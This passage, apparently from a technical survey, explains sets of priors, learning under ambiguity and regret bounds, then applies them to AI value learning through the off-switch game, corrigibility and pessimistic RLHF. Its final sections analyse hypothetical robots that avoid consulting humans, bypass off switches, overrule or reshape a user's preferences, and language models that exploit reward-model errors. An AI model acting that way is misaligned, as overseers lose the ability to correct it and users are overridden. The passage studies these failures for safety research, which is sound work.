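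Kosoy replies that one can ask the same about Bayes' rule, which also ties an agent's later beliefs to its earlier ones. She treats the update as an answer to the question of what later versions of an agent should do if the earlier version can make them act well by its own standards. This question is sensible for designing learning algorithms, because an algorithm's performance guarantees are usually stated relative to its prior. A designer who wants such a guarantee has reason to choose an update that preserves it.

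The comparison with Bayes' rule holds only in part. An agent with one prior can satisfy both consequentialism and dynamic consistency, so if it follows its earlier valuation, it does no worse by its later one. The infra-Bayesian agent has to give up consequentialism, and the formula doesn't justify doing so.

Kosoy also allows that an agent may have reason to trust its later self's judgement over its current one, for example when the later self has finished a long computation. If the agent includes the computation's possible results among its observations from the start, the usual update applies. If it didn't foresee them, its original plan contains no instructions for them, and the rule gives it no reason to prefer the old valuation to the better-informed one.

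## Whether repeated observation shrinks the set of priors

An agent that keeps observing may lose its ambiguity, and most of the failures described so far would then disappear. In the urn with 30 red balls, a fully updating agent reverses a plan only if its range for $b$ includes values both above and below 1/3. If the whole range lies above 1/3, blue is more likely than red under every prior, both before and after the announcement. Even a range that still includes 1/3 does less harm as it narrows, because the most a broker can charge for the first exchange is the highest $b$ minus 1/3.

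Suppose the agent sees balls drawn from the urn with replacement. If each prior fixes the number of blue balls and treats the draws as independent, full updating leaves the range for $b$ unchanged, as it did for Hill's venture capitalist. The draws can change a prior's estimate of $b$ only if that prior assigns positive probability to more than one composition of the urn. Even if every prior in the set does so, the range may stay the same.

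### Belief inertia

Belief inertia means that an agent's range of predictions stays as wide as it started, no matter how much evidence arrives. Hibshman and Weninger list it alongside dilation as a standard problem for sets of priors.

The usual example is a coin of unknown bias. Beta distributions are a standard family of priors for an unknown probability, and each has a mean $m$ between 0 and 1 and a positive strength $s$. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, such a prior gives heads on the next toss a probability of

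$$\frac{h + sm}{n + s}.$$

The prior therefore acts like $s$ earlier tosses, of which a share $m$ landed heads.

Now let the agent's set contain every Beta prior, and suppose the coin lands heads 90 times in 100 tosses. The prior with mean 0.01 and strength 99,900 still gives heads a probability of only about 0.011. In fact, for any number $q$ strictly between 0 and 1, some prior in the set predicts exactly $q$. It has mean

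$$m = q + \frac{qn - h}{s},$$

with $s$ large enough to keep $m$ between 0 and 1. The agent's predictions fill the interval (0, 1) before the first toss and after any finite number of tosses, so its worst-case value for a bet on either side stays at 0.

Each prior's prediction eventually approaches the observed frequency. But this takes longer for stronger priors, and no number of tosses is enough to bring every prior's prediction close to that frequency at once.

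Caprio, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces*, show that updating also leaves the set of all priors over a parameter $\theta$ unchanged if the likelihood $w(\theta)$ of the observation is always positive. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior by $w(\theta)$ and rescales the result, so multiplying by $1/w(\theta)$ and rescaling again reverses the update. Every distribution is therefore the posterior of some prior. They trace this result to Walley.

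### Limiting the strength of the priors

The agent can avoid inertia by fixing the strength $s$ and still allowing every mean. Its predictions then run from $h/(n+s)$ to $(h+s)/(n+s)$, an interval of width

$$\frac{s}{n+s}.$$

The table shows the result for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time.

| Tosses | Strength 2 | Strength 20 | Every strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
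| 10 | 0.58 to 0.75 | 0.23 to 0.90 | 0 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.69 to 0.71 | 0.58 to 0.75 | 0 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.699 to 0.701 | 0.69 to 0.71 | 0 to 1 |

An agent can therefore begin with no opinion about the next toss and still learn. It values a bet on heads as if it had seen $s$ extra tosses, all of them tails. Allowing priors of every strength up to $s$ gives the same intervals, so the set only needs an upper limit on the strength of its priors.

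The limit on prior strength can't be derived from the evidence, so someone has to choose it by deciding how cautious the agent should be. An agent with strength 20 needs ten times as many tosses as one with strength 2 to reach the same precision.

### Repeated draws from the same urn

In 2002, Massimo Marinacci studied repeated draws with replacement from an Ellsberg urn. According to Epstein and Schneider's *Learning Under Ambiguity* (2007), he showed that ambiguity disappears in the long run.

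A simplified version of the urn with 30 red balls shows how. Suppose the agent knows that the urn holds either 15 or 45 blue balls, and its priors give 45 a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. A blue draw is three times as likely if the urn holds 45 blue balls, and a green draw is three times as likely if it holds 15. Each blue draw therefore triples the odds of 45 blue balls, each green draw divides them by three, and red draws have no effect. The table shows the two most extreme priors after the agent has seen four more blue balls than green.

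| | Lowest prior | Highest prior |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of 45 blue balls, before | 1 to 9 | 9 to 1 |
| Chance that the next ball is blue, before | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Odds of 45 blue balls, after | 9 to 1 | 729 to 1 |
| Chance that the next ball is blue, after | 0.467 | 0.4995 |

The whole range now lies above 1/3. The agent prefers "blue or green" in menu A and blue in menu B, and it would keep both bets after hearing "not green".

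The highest odds are still 81 times the lowest, as they were before the draws, so by this measure the two priors are no closer. Caprio and colleagues prove more generally that updating two priors on the same positive likelihood leaves their distance in Hilbert's projective metric (a measure based on such ratios) unchanged. The predictions converge only because the evidence pushes both sets of odds far in the same direction. If the original set had allowed every probability strictly between 0 and 1 for the urn with 45 blue balls, the ratio would have had no limit, and the result would again have been belief inertia.

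An agent's ambiguity can fade even if the agent never identifies the right urn. Marinacci and Massari (2019), in *Learning from ambiguous and misspecified models*, show that this happens when the models supported by the evidence all make the same predictions. Their conditions also cover agents whose models are all wrong, so an agent may lose its ambiguity without having found the truth.

Some researchers doubt that a model should make ambiguity vanish in this setting. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* cites a 2015 experiment by Nicholls and colleagues in which violations of the sure-thing principle persisted. It proposes an agent that updates only the priors that pass a plausibility test against the data. Ambiguity may remain for this agent.

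### Learning only what stays the same

Epstein and Schneider ask what an agent can learn when only part of its environment stays the same. In their example, an urn holds five balls. A fair coin toss decides whether one of them, the coin ball, is black or white. The other four include at least one of each colour, and the agent knows nothing else about them. The coin and the urn never change, so past draws are a good guide to future ones.

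In one version, the agent draws repeatedly from this urn with replacement. In the other, the coin ball keeps its colour, but a new administrator replaces the other four balls before every draw, without knowing what happened earlier. The two versions look the same before the first draw. But after drawing a black ball, the agent has better reason to expect another black ball from the fixed urn than from the changing one.

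The model describes the lasting feature by a parameter $\theta$, here the colour of the coin ball. The agent has a set of priors $M_0$ over $\theta$ and a set $L$ of likelihoods. Each likelihood gives the chance of every observation for each value of $\theta$, and a different one may apply to every draw. After $t$ draws, the agent updates in five steps:

1. It considers every theory of how the sample arose. A theory consists of one prior $\mu_0$ from $M_0$ and one likelihood from $L$ for each past draw.
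2. It calculates how probable each theory made the whole sample:
$$\int \prod_{j=1}^{t} \ell_j(s_j \mid \theta)\, d\mu_0(\theta).$$
3. It discards every theory that gave the sample less than $\alpha$ times the probability that the best theory gave it, where $\alpha$ is a threshold between 0 and 1.
4. It applies Bayes' rule to each remaining theory, which produces a set of posteriors for $\theta$.
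5. It combines each posterior with every likelihood in $L$ to predict the next draw.

The test resembles the threshold rules for single observations, but the agent repeats it on the full sample after every draw, so a theory it discarded earlier can return. In the last step, the agent uses all of $L$ because it doesn't expect to learn anything about the next administrator from past ones.

Suppose the first ball is black and $\alpha = 5/7$. Let $k$ be the expected number of black balls among the four that aren't the coin ball, where $k$ can be anything from 1 to 3. Under a theory with a given $k$, the probability of drawing black was $(2k+1)/10$, which is at most 7/10. The agent keeps the theories under which this probability was at least $\alpha \cdot 7/10 = 1/2$, so $k$ must be at least 2. Under the remaining theories, the probability that the coin ball is black is now between 4/7 and 3/5.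 For the next draw from the changing urn, $k$ can again be anything from 1 to 3.

| | Lowest chance of black, before any draw | Lowest chance of black, after one black ball |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed urn | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Changing urn | 0.30 | 0.31 |

More draws can also make the agent less certain for a while. It begins with a probability of exactly 1/2 for a black coin ball. With $\alpha = 0.1$, three black balls in the first five draws widen this to a range from 0.4 to 0.8, because the agent doesn't know how much of the result to attribute to the other balls. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the range keeps widening between the fifth and the twentieth draw before it narrows. A white ball after a long run of black ones can widen it again.

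In both versions, the agent's one-step beliefs combine into a rectangular set, so the agent never abandons a plan, but the drawbacks of rectangularity described earlier still apply.

### What remains ambiguous in the long run

Epstein and Schneider prove that the agent eventually becomes certain of one value of $\theta$ if:

- $\theta$ has finitely many possible values, and the observed frequencies settle down;
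- one value, $\theta^*$, explains those frequencies better than any other when the agent may choose the most favourable likelihood for each observation;
- at least one prior gives $\theta^*$ a positive probability, and every prior that does so gives it at least some fixed minimum.

The last condition rules out belief inertia, much as the limit on strength did for the coin. The agent's predictions then approach the set of likelihoods for $\theta^*$. In the changing urn, if more than half of the draws are black, the agent becomes certain that the coin ball is black but still thinks the chance of black on the next draw could be anything from 2/5 to 4/5.

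But this certainty can be mistaken. Suppose the coin ball is white and every administrator includes three black balls among the other four. The share of black draws then approaches 3/5, and the agent becomes certain that the coin ball is black. In its best theory, the other four balls included three black ones whenever it drew black and only one whenever it drew white. The agent discards the true theory because it explains the draws less well than this one, which is fitted to each draw in hindsight. The agent is wrong about the coin ball, but its predicted range for the chance of black, 2/5 to 4/5, still contains the true chance of 3/5.

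The same division between what the agent can and can't learn appears in an application to the stock market. The investor's range for the average monthly return after $t$ months is

$$\bar r_t \pm \left(\bar\lambda + \frac{\sigma \sqrt{-2\ln\alpha}}{\sqrt t}\right),$$

where $\bar r_t$ is the average return so far and $\sigma$ measures how much returns vary. The second term in the brackets shrinks as data accumulate. The first, $\bar\lambda$, stands for influences that the investor doesn't expect ever to understand, and stays the same.

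With $\bar\lambda = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.15$, an investor who had learned from American returns since 1926 would have put 5.8% of her wealth in stocks at the end of 1976 and 59.3% at the end of 2004. A comparable Bayesian's stock share shows no such upward trend. If $\bar\lambda$ is positive, the investor may stay out of the market even after seeing a lot of data.

### When repeated updates reach a fixed point

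An agent's set of priors might also stop changing while ambiguity remains. Such a set is called a fixed point because the update leaves it unchanged. Caprio and colleagues study when a fixed point exists and when repeated updates lead to it. They measure the distance between two sets as the largest distance from a member of either set to the nearest member of the other.

If the possible states form a compact space, any update that changes continuously with the set of priors it acts on has a fixed point. We can infer little about learning from this alone, because the set of all priors is a fixed point of Bayesian updating, and so is a single prior that is certain of one value of $\theta$, right or wrong. The agent also may not reach a fixed point.

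The agent's set of priors converges if each update reduces the distance between any two different sets by at least some fixed factor greater than one. The update then has only one fixed point, which the agent's set approaches from any starting set. For example, suppose an unknown probability moves halfway towards a target that can be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 at each step. The set of possible probabilities then converges to the whole interval from 0.4 to 0.6.

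| Step | Starting from no knowledge | Starting from exactly 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.425 to 0.575 |
| Limit | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |

The first agent becomes more certain and the second less certain, until they agree. Caprio and colleagues prove a similar result for continuous-time random processes, provided the possible laws of motion all bring different starting points together at some minimum rate.

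Real evidence varies, so the agent applies a different update each time. Caprio and colleagues also cover this case, assuming that a larger set always leads to a larger updated set. They bound every sequence of updates between two simpler ones. The lower sequence starts from the smallest set allowed and applies the intersection of all possible updates at each step. The upper sequence starts from the largest set allowed and applies their combined range. If these two bounding updates are continuous, both bounding sequences converge. If they converge to the same set, so does every sequence of updates, whatever the order of the evidence. Otherwise, the agent's set may keep moving between the two limits.

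These theorems describe when an agent forgets its initial beliefs. In the moving-target example, both agents reach the same beliefs even though neither has observed anything, because the process erases the beliefs they started with. A Bayesian update on a fixed likelihood doesn't erase differences in this way, as the constant ratio of 81 in the urn example showed. Finding out whether an agent has learned something useful requires looking at how well it acts.

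### Learning as low regret

Infra-Bayesian theory measures learning by regret. In Gelb's sequence, a hypothesis $\Lambda$ assigns to each policy $\pi$ a closed, convex set $\Lambda(\pi)$ of distributions over what may happen. If $\ell$ is the agent's total loss, its regret is

$$R(\pi, \Lambda) = \max_{p \in \Lambda(\pi)} E_p[\ell] \;-\; \min_{\pi'} \max_{p \in \Lambda(\pi')} E_p[\ell].$$

The last term is the smallest loss that an agent could guarantee if it knew from the start that $\Lambda$ was true. A class of hypotheses is learnable if some family of policies makes the regret for each hypothesis in the class approach zero as the weight the agent gives later rounds approaches the weight it gives early ones. The total loss is scaled to stay between 0 and 1.

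An agent can learn such a hypothesis without finding the true distribution within it. In Kosoy's example, every second bit of a sequence is zero. An agent predicting the bits has learned this hypothesis once it reliably predicts those zeros and does as well on the other bits as it could guarantee, even if it still doesn't know how the other bits behave.

An agent with a prior over its hypotheses will learn them if they are learnable at all. Suppose it gives each $\Lambda_i$ a positive weight $w_i$ and follows the policy $\pi^*$ with the lowest average regret. Regret is never negative, so for any other policy $\pi'$,

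$$w_i\,R(\pi^*, \Lambda_i) \;\le\; \sum_j w_j\,R(\pi^*, \Lambda_j) \;\le\; \sum_j w_j\,R(\pi', \Lambda_j).$$

If some family of policies learns every hypothesis, the right side goes to zero, and so does the regret of $\pi^*$ for each hypothesis. A hypothesis with a small weight may take much longer to learn, because the bound on its regret is the right side divided by $w_i$.

The agent needs only one of its sets to contain the truth, but a large set may guarantee so little that learning it hardly helps. A smaller set gives a stronger guarantee but is more likely to exclude the truth.

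### Bounds for bandits and online decisions

Researchers often study bandit problems to measure how fast an agent learns. In these problems, the agent repeatedly chooses one of several options and sees only the result of its choice. In Kosoy's 2024 work on imprecise bandits, each option has a fixed but unknown set of distributions over outcomes, and an adversary picks a distribution from the chosen option's set in every round. The agent knows which assignments of sets to options are possible. Its regret measures how far its reward falls short of what the best option guarantees on average.

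Kosoy gives an algorithm for classes of hypotheses that resemble linear bandits, where expected reward depends linearly on unknown parameters. Its regret over $N$ rounds grows roughly like $\sqrt{N}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so its average regret per round falls roughly like $1/\sqrt{N}$. The bound also depends on the geometry of the sets of distributions, a dependence that does not arise when every option has a single distribution.

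Appel and Kosoy's 2025 paper on robust online decision making covers a wider range of problems. Each model assigns a convex set of distributions to every decision, and the adversary can use the whole history to choose a distribution from that set. Their upper and lower bounds on regret don't match, but are close enough to determine which classes an agent can learn with regret that grows like $N^\alpha$ for some $\alpha < 1$. They apply the theory to linear bandits and to reinforcement learning with finitely many states. They don't address whether an agent could compute the required decisions efficiently.

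### What the agent never tries

An agent with low regret against a large set can remain ignorant of things it could easily have found out. Suppose the urn with 30 red balls also holds either 15 or 45 blue balls, and the agent treats both possibilities as a single hypothesis. It bets on red or blue in each of 10,000 draws with replacement, and learns only whether its bet won.

A bet on red wins a third of the time with either urn, so its results give no information about the number of blue balls. If the urn holds 15 blue balls, each bet on blue yields 1/6 fewer wins on average than a bet on red, so no plan that ever bets on blue can guarantee as many expected wins as always betting on red. A maxmin agent therefore never tries blue, however many rounds remain. It has no regret if the urn holds 15 blue balls, but it misses about 1,667 wins if the urn holds 45.

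The agent could have found out which urn it had with little expected loss. Suppose it bets on blue 166 times and then continues only if it wins more than a third of those bets. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, the chance of a wrong decision is at most $e^{-166/18}$, or about 1 in 10,000. Whichever urn it is, the plan's expected number of wins is therefore at most about 28 below that of always choosing the better bet.

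The investor in the earlier example doesn't face this problem, because she sees stock returns whether or not she owns stocks. Maxmin also doesn't always prevent exploration. It does so when the agent has a safe option that gives it no information. In the machine with two buttons and fixed wiring, the agent had no safe option, and pressing either button showed it how the machine was wired.

The agent will explore if it treats the two urns as separate hypotheses, each with its own weight. Trying blue 166 times is then better than always betting on red if the urn with 45 blue balls has a weight of at least about 2%. The trial still adds about 140 expected wins if the agent allows any weight between 0.1 and 0.9 and judges plans by the worst of these. If it allows weights down to zero, it goes back to betting on red. The lower limit on the weight, which lets the agent learn from the draws it sees,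 therefore also gives it a reason to make informative bets.

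## Consequences for AI systems that learn human values

An AI system that tries to do what people want, without knowing exactly what that is, can act on its best guess or ask first. If it judges its options by their worst case over a set of priors, it may prefer not to ask, for the same reason that the agent with the urn pays not to hear an announcement. This matters most when asking also gives people a chance to stop the system.

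### Why plan for the least favourable values

Designers can't write down everything people care about, and a system that pursues an incomplete objective may sacrifice whatever the objective leaves out. Neth illustrates this with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then starved. A designer can instead give the system several hypotheses about human values and let it learn which is right. The maxmin formula applies here if each state of the world includes what the human wants.

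Suppose one plan scores 10 under one hypothesis and −4 under another, while a second plan scores 2 under both. With equal weights, the first plan has the higher average, 3 against 2, but the second has the better worst case. A system that searches through many plans for the highest average tends to find plans that score far too high under one mistaken hypothesis, and ranking plans by their worst case gives some protection against this. Neth adds that many people are sensitive to ambiguity and may want AI systems to reflect that.

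Comparing plans by their worst case across hypotheses about a person's utility only makes sense if the hypotheses share a common scale, and people's choices don't provide one. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* that a robot can learn someone's utility from their preferences only up to a non-decreasing transformation. If plan A scores 3 and 2 under two hypotheses and plan B scores 1 and 4, A has the better worst case, by 2 to 1. Dividing the second hypothesis's scores by four doesn't change how it ranks the plans, but B then has the better worst case, by 1 to 1/2.

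### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot whose goal is to maximise a human's utility, but which is unsure what that utility is. The robot is considering one action, worth an unknown amount $U$ to the human, and chooses among three moves.

| Robot's move | Payoff to both |
|---|---|
| Act at once, bypassing the off switch | $U$ |
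| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | $U$ if the human allows it, 0 if she switches the robot off |

A rational human who knows $U$ allows the action only if it does her no harm, so waiting pays $\max(U, 0)$. For a robot with a single prior,

$$E[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(E[U],\,0),$$

and the inequality is strict if the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the reasoning exactly analogous to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value, because the human's decision reveals the sign of $U$.

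Neth retells Stuart Russell's example of a robot called Rob that considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18 on average.

The argument depends on the link between the switch and $U$. If lightning were as likely to switch the robot off when $U$ is high as when it is low, waiting could never beat the better of the other two moves. A human who makes mistakes lies between these cases. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that she allows the action, and $C$ the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. If the robot's belief about $U$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting is

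$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C).$$

The robot gains more from waiting if it is uncertain and if the human's approval responds strongly to $U$. Waiting makes it worse off if it already has a strong opinion and the human often overrules it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool. They also warn designers against simply making the robot more uncertain, since a robot with too little confidence in its judgement will be ineffective.

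### What a set of priors changes

Neth argues that this result relies on the strong assumptions behind Good's theorem. A robot with imprecise beliefs violates them, so it may choose not to learn what people prefer. Neth grants that designers could avoid building such robots, but considers it a significant drawback if AI systems can't share people's attitudes to ambiguity.

However, the objection doesn't apply to the original game, in which the human is rational and knows $U$. Waiting then pays at least as much as either alternative in every state, and therefore under every prior in the set:

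$$\min_{p \in P} E_p[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max\Big(\min_{p \in P} E_p[U],\; 0\Big).$$

So a maxmin robot defers too. It would do so even if the human could only answer its question and the robot made the decision, because a "yes" would rule out every state in which the action harms her. Ambiguity about what the human wants therefore causes no problem here, but problems arise when the robot is also unsure how her answer relates to what she wants.

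### Booking a hotel on an uncertain answer

In a hypothetical example, booking a hotel has a value of 1 if Alice will like it and −1 if she won't, and the chance that she will is 0.6. If Rob asks her, she says yes half the time, but Rob has no idea how her answer relates to whether she will like the hotel.

Let $q$ be the chance that Alice will like it given that she says yes. The two answers are equally likely, so the chance given a "no" must be $1.2 - q$ for the overall chance to be 0.6. Neither chance can exceed 1, so each can be anything from 0.2 to 1. Rob can assign a value to each whole plan before Alice answers.

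| Plan | Expected value | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Book whatever she says | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Book only if she says yes | $q - 0.5$ | −0.3 |
| Book only if she says no | $0.7 - q$ | −0.3 |
| Never book | 0 | 0 |

After either answer, the chance that she will like the hotel dilates from 0.6 to a range of 0.2 to 1. Booking then has a worst-case value of −0.6, and what Rob does depends on how it handles this change.

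| How Rob handles the answer | Before the answer | After either answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian updating, foreseeing its own choice | prefers to book without asking, worth 0.2 | doesn't book, worth 0 |
| Keeping its plan | has no objection to asking | books |
| Using the rectangular hull | values booking at −0.6 and plans to do nothing | doesn't book |

With full updating, Rob would accept a loss of up to 0.2 to avoid asking Alice. If it keeps its plan, it hears her answer but books the hotel even when she says no. With the rectangular hull, Rob gives up a booking that is worth 0.2 under every prior it started with. If Rob used the hull only when it expected an answer, it would still prefer not to ask.

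None of these robots does what Alice says. Following her answer is better than always booking only if $q$ is above 0.7, in which case she is more likely than not to dislike a hotel she has turned down. If Rob knew that $q$ was at least 0.75, it would ask and then obey under all three approaches. It could learn this by comparing her answers with how she felt about the hotels afterwards, but only if it asks.

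### Listening and obeying

Removing the aversion to information is therefore not enough to make a system accept correction. Neth makes this point about robots with a single prior as well. In his example, Rob thinks the hotel's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40, and deferring to Alice is worth 40.5 if she always answers correctly. If she gives the wrong answer with probability $\epsilon$, that drops to $40.5 - 41\epsilon$, so Rob prefers to book without asking once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 1.2%.

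Good's theorem still holds in this example. If Rob could hear the answer and then decide for itself, it would never object to hearing it. But at an error rate of 2%, it would book whatever Alice said. Deferring gives Rob information but removes its option to overrule her, and Good's theorem applies only to the information.

Rob's refusal may be sensible if its prior is good. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Milli and colleagues' result that a robot can serve an imperfectly rational person better by acting on her inferred preferences than by following her literal instructions. Neth worries that designers would then have to get the prior right, which is presumably as hard as specifying the right objective. He imagines Rob being so confident in a plan to stop climate change that it goes ahead without asking, although the plan permanently turns the sky orange.

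Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention another way a robot could value information without accepting correction. In their game, the human's decision is the only source of information about $U$. If there were other sources, the robot might disable its off switch, consult them, and then decide for itself.

### People who make mistakes or can't compare

In Benavoli and colleagues' version of the game, the human first tells the robot which options she prefers. The robot estimates her utility from these preferences, then carries out its proposal, keeps the status quo, or defers to her. She makes random errors when choosing between options that are nearly equally good. If she never errs, deferring is always optimal for an uncertain robot. If she does err and the robot is certain of her utility, deferring is never optimal. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deference to a fallible human, but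 it isn't sufficient, because her errors may outweigh what the robot would learn.

In 1,000 simulated cases, a robot learned from 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's utility never deferred. Three ways of representing the remaining uncertainty, two of them approximate, led to fairly similar decisions. Asking must also sacrifice little utility, because if it sacrifices any, a robot with no uncertainty won't defer even to a rational human.

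In another of their models, the human can't tell two options apart if their utilities are too close, so deferring may yield a set of payoffs instead of one. Whether the robot should defer can then depend on whether it compares the lowest or the highest payoff in that set with its other options. Using the lowest is more cautious, but it makes deference harder to justify and so can make the robot less willing to let the human decide.

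People may also be unable to rank options because they care about several things at once, such as comfort and price. The robot then has a utility function for each and rejects only options that another option dominates. Deferring to a rational human is never dominated for an uncertain robot, so this rule always permits it. But acting at once may also be undominated, in which case the rule doesn't require the robot to defer. Bradley and Steele's rule for incomplete preferences likewise permits an agent to accept free evidence but doesn't always require it. Benavoli and colleagues expect a robot that has to learn several utility functions to be less certain and so defer more often.

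A second paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), considers how developers collect preferences for training language models. They usually show a person two answers and make her pick one, even if she finds them incomparable. Suppose one answer is kinder and the other more frank. She may pick the kinder one today and the franker one next week, depending on which quality she weighs more at the time. A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will treat the reversal as a mistake, and so have less reason to defer to her. Letting people say that they can't compare two answers would avoid this.

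### When the human knows less than the system

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its main example, an AI assistant has code that deletes files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a utility of 0.

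| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The best pair of strategies raises the average to 7/4 by having the assistant run the older code without asking and ask only about the newer code. This holds even though the human is perfectly rational. The assistant loses nothing by always deferring if the human's observations make its own redundant, or by never deferring if its observations make hers redundant.

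Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often, although one might expect either change to encourage deference. Letting the two exchange short messages can also reduce deference, because it gives them new ways to coordinate.

Ambiguity adds a reversal of the kind familiar from the urn. To vary the example, suppose the assistant knows only that the chance $v$ of version 2.0 is between 0.2 and 0.8. The same plan is now worth

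$$\tfrac{1}{2}(3 - 4v) + \tfrac{1}{2}(5v) = 1.5 + 0.5v,$$

or 1.6 in the worst case, and no other plan guarantees as much. A high $v$ makes the older code more likely to fail but the newer code more likely to work. Once the assistant sees that it has the older code, only the first effect matters. Running the code then has a worst-case value of −0.2, so a fully updating assistant abandons the plan and switches itself off. It doesn't ask, because the human expects questions only about newer code and would agree in exactly the case where the older code fails.

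Some researchers would rather build acceptance of correction, often called corrigibility, into the system's goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that a small set of utilities guarantees corrigibility in an adapted one-step version of Garber and colleagues' game. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving a shutdown instruction strict priority over any task, so that no gain from the task can outweigh it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the off-switch result requires an agent that already tries to optimise a human's utility, and offers a method that works for any goal. These approaches seem better suited to correction than relying on the value of information, since a robot may hear an instruction and still have reason to ignore it.

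### Changed values and wrong hypotheses

A plan-keeping agent keeps acting on its original valuation, which may be wrong. Suppose Alice's chance of liking the hotel is really 0.3 but is 0.6 under every prior in Rob's set. If Rob keeps its plan, it books after either answer and loses 0.4 on average. With full updating or the rectangular hull, it doesn't book after hearing her answer, so it loses nothing. Rob's change of mind looked like a failure when judged by its original valuation, but it protects Alice from an error in that valuation. However, a fully updating Rob would avoid asking her if it could, and would then book the hotel anyway.

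If Alice's tastes may change before the trip, Rob can treat the change as one more thing to observe and plan for. The designer still has to decide which of her preferences count. If Rob's utility depends on what she wanted when it made the plan, it will carry out her old wishes over her later objections. If it depends on what she wants at the time of the trip, Rob may gain by changing her tastes to ones that are easier to satisfy. Neth raises this worry and notes that even a proposal might change her preferences. Asking her would then not be free in the sense Good's theorem requires.

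A change that none of Rob's hypotheses allowed for is harder to handle. Machina argued that an agent should keep to its plan because it has already borne the risks it accepted, but this argument depends on the preferences behind the plan still being the right ones. After hearing from Alice, Rob may change its mind because her answer removed a hedge, or because it showed that Rob had misunderstood her from the start. Keeping the plan is defensible in the first case but seems stubborn in the second. The update rules take the set of priors and the utilities as given, so Rob can't use them to determine which case it is in.

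### Worst-case training over several reward models

The current practice closest to maxmin choice over human values is a technique for training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Training then adjusts the language model to score well, with a penalty for departing from its earlier behaviour. The language model may learn to exploit errors in the reward model, for example by writing longer answers that score higher without being better.

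One defence is to train several reward models and be pessimistic when they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, compare three ways of doing this, which Coste and colleagues introduced. An answer's score can be the mean of the models' scores, the lowest of them, or the mean minus a multiple of their variance. Hahami and colleagues derive all three from one formula,

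$$\tilde r = -\beta \log E\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

where $r$ is the uncertain reward. An imagined adversary can shift probability towards low rewards, but pays a cost for moving away from the original distribution. A high $\beta$ makes this expensive, and the result approaches the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the result approaches the lowest score. The variance rule is exact if the uncertainty is normally distributed.

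In one illustration, eight of ten reward models give a suspect answer a score of 1, and two flag it with a score of −1. The mean score is 0.6 and the lowest is −1.

| $\beta$ | Formula | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.96 |

At a low $\beta$, the variance rule gives the answer a worse score than any of the ten models did. Taking the lowest score instead discards the other models' scores, which Hahami and colleagues use to explain reports that this method can do worse than taking the mean when the models are few or make similar errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that models trained from different random starting points don't necessarily make different errors. If every model overrates the same bad answer, even the lowest score will be too high.

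The formula has the same form as multiplier preferences, so an agent that used it to evaluate whole plans would have no reason to reverse them, unlike one that used the lowest score. But in training, the rules apply to each answer separately. Suppose one reward model scores a system's answers to two questions 1 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 1. Both models give the system an average of 1/2, but taking the lowest score for each answer gives an average of 0. The two answers no longer hedge each other because the adversary can pick a different reward model for each one, much as the rectangular hull lets it pick a different urn at each step.

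Other recent work also builds pessimism into training. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) presents a method that learns directly from preferences and uses the lowest reward over an ensemble. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) adds uncertainty about rewards to the training objective, estimating it from ensembles or by prompting language models.

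### What this implies for present systems

These methods use the worst case to score answers during training, but they don't produce a system that holds a set of priors about its users and decides whether to consult those users. The language model doesn't choose which comparisons people make or whether the reward models learn from them, so it can't refuse the information. Neth says that nothing in the transformer architecture of current language models obviously corresponds to the decision rules in his argument. Nobody has shown that present systems follow the maxmin rule or any of the update rules described here.

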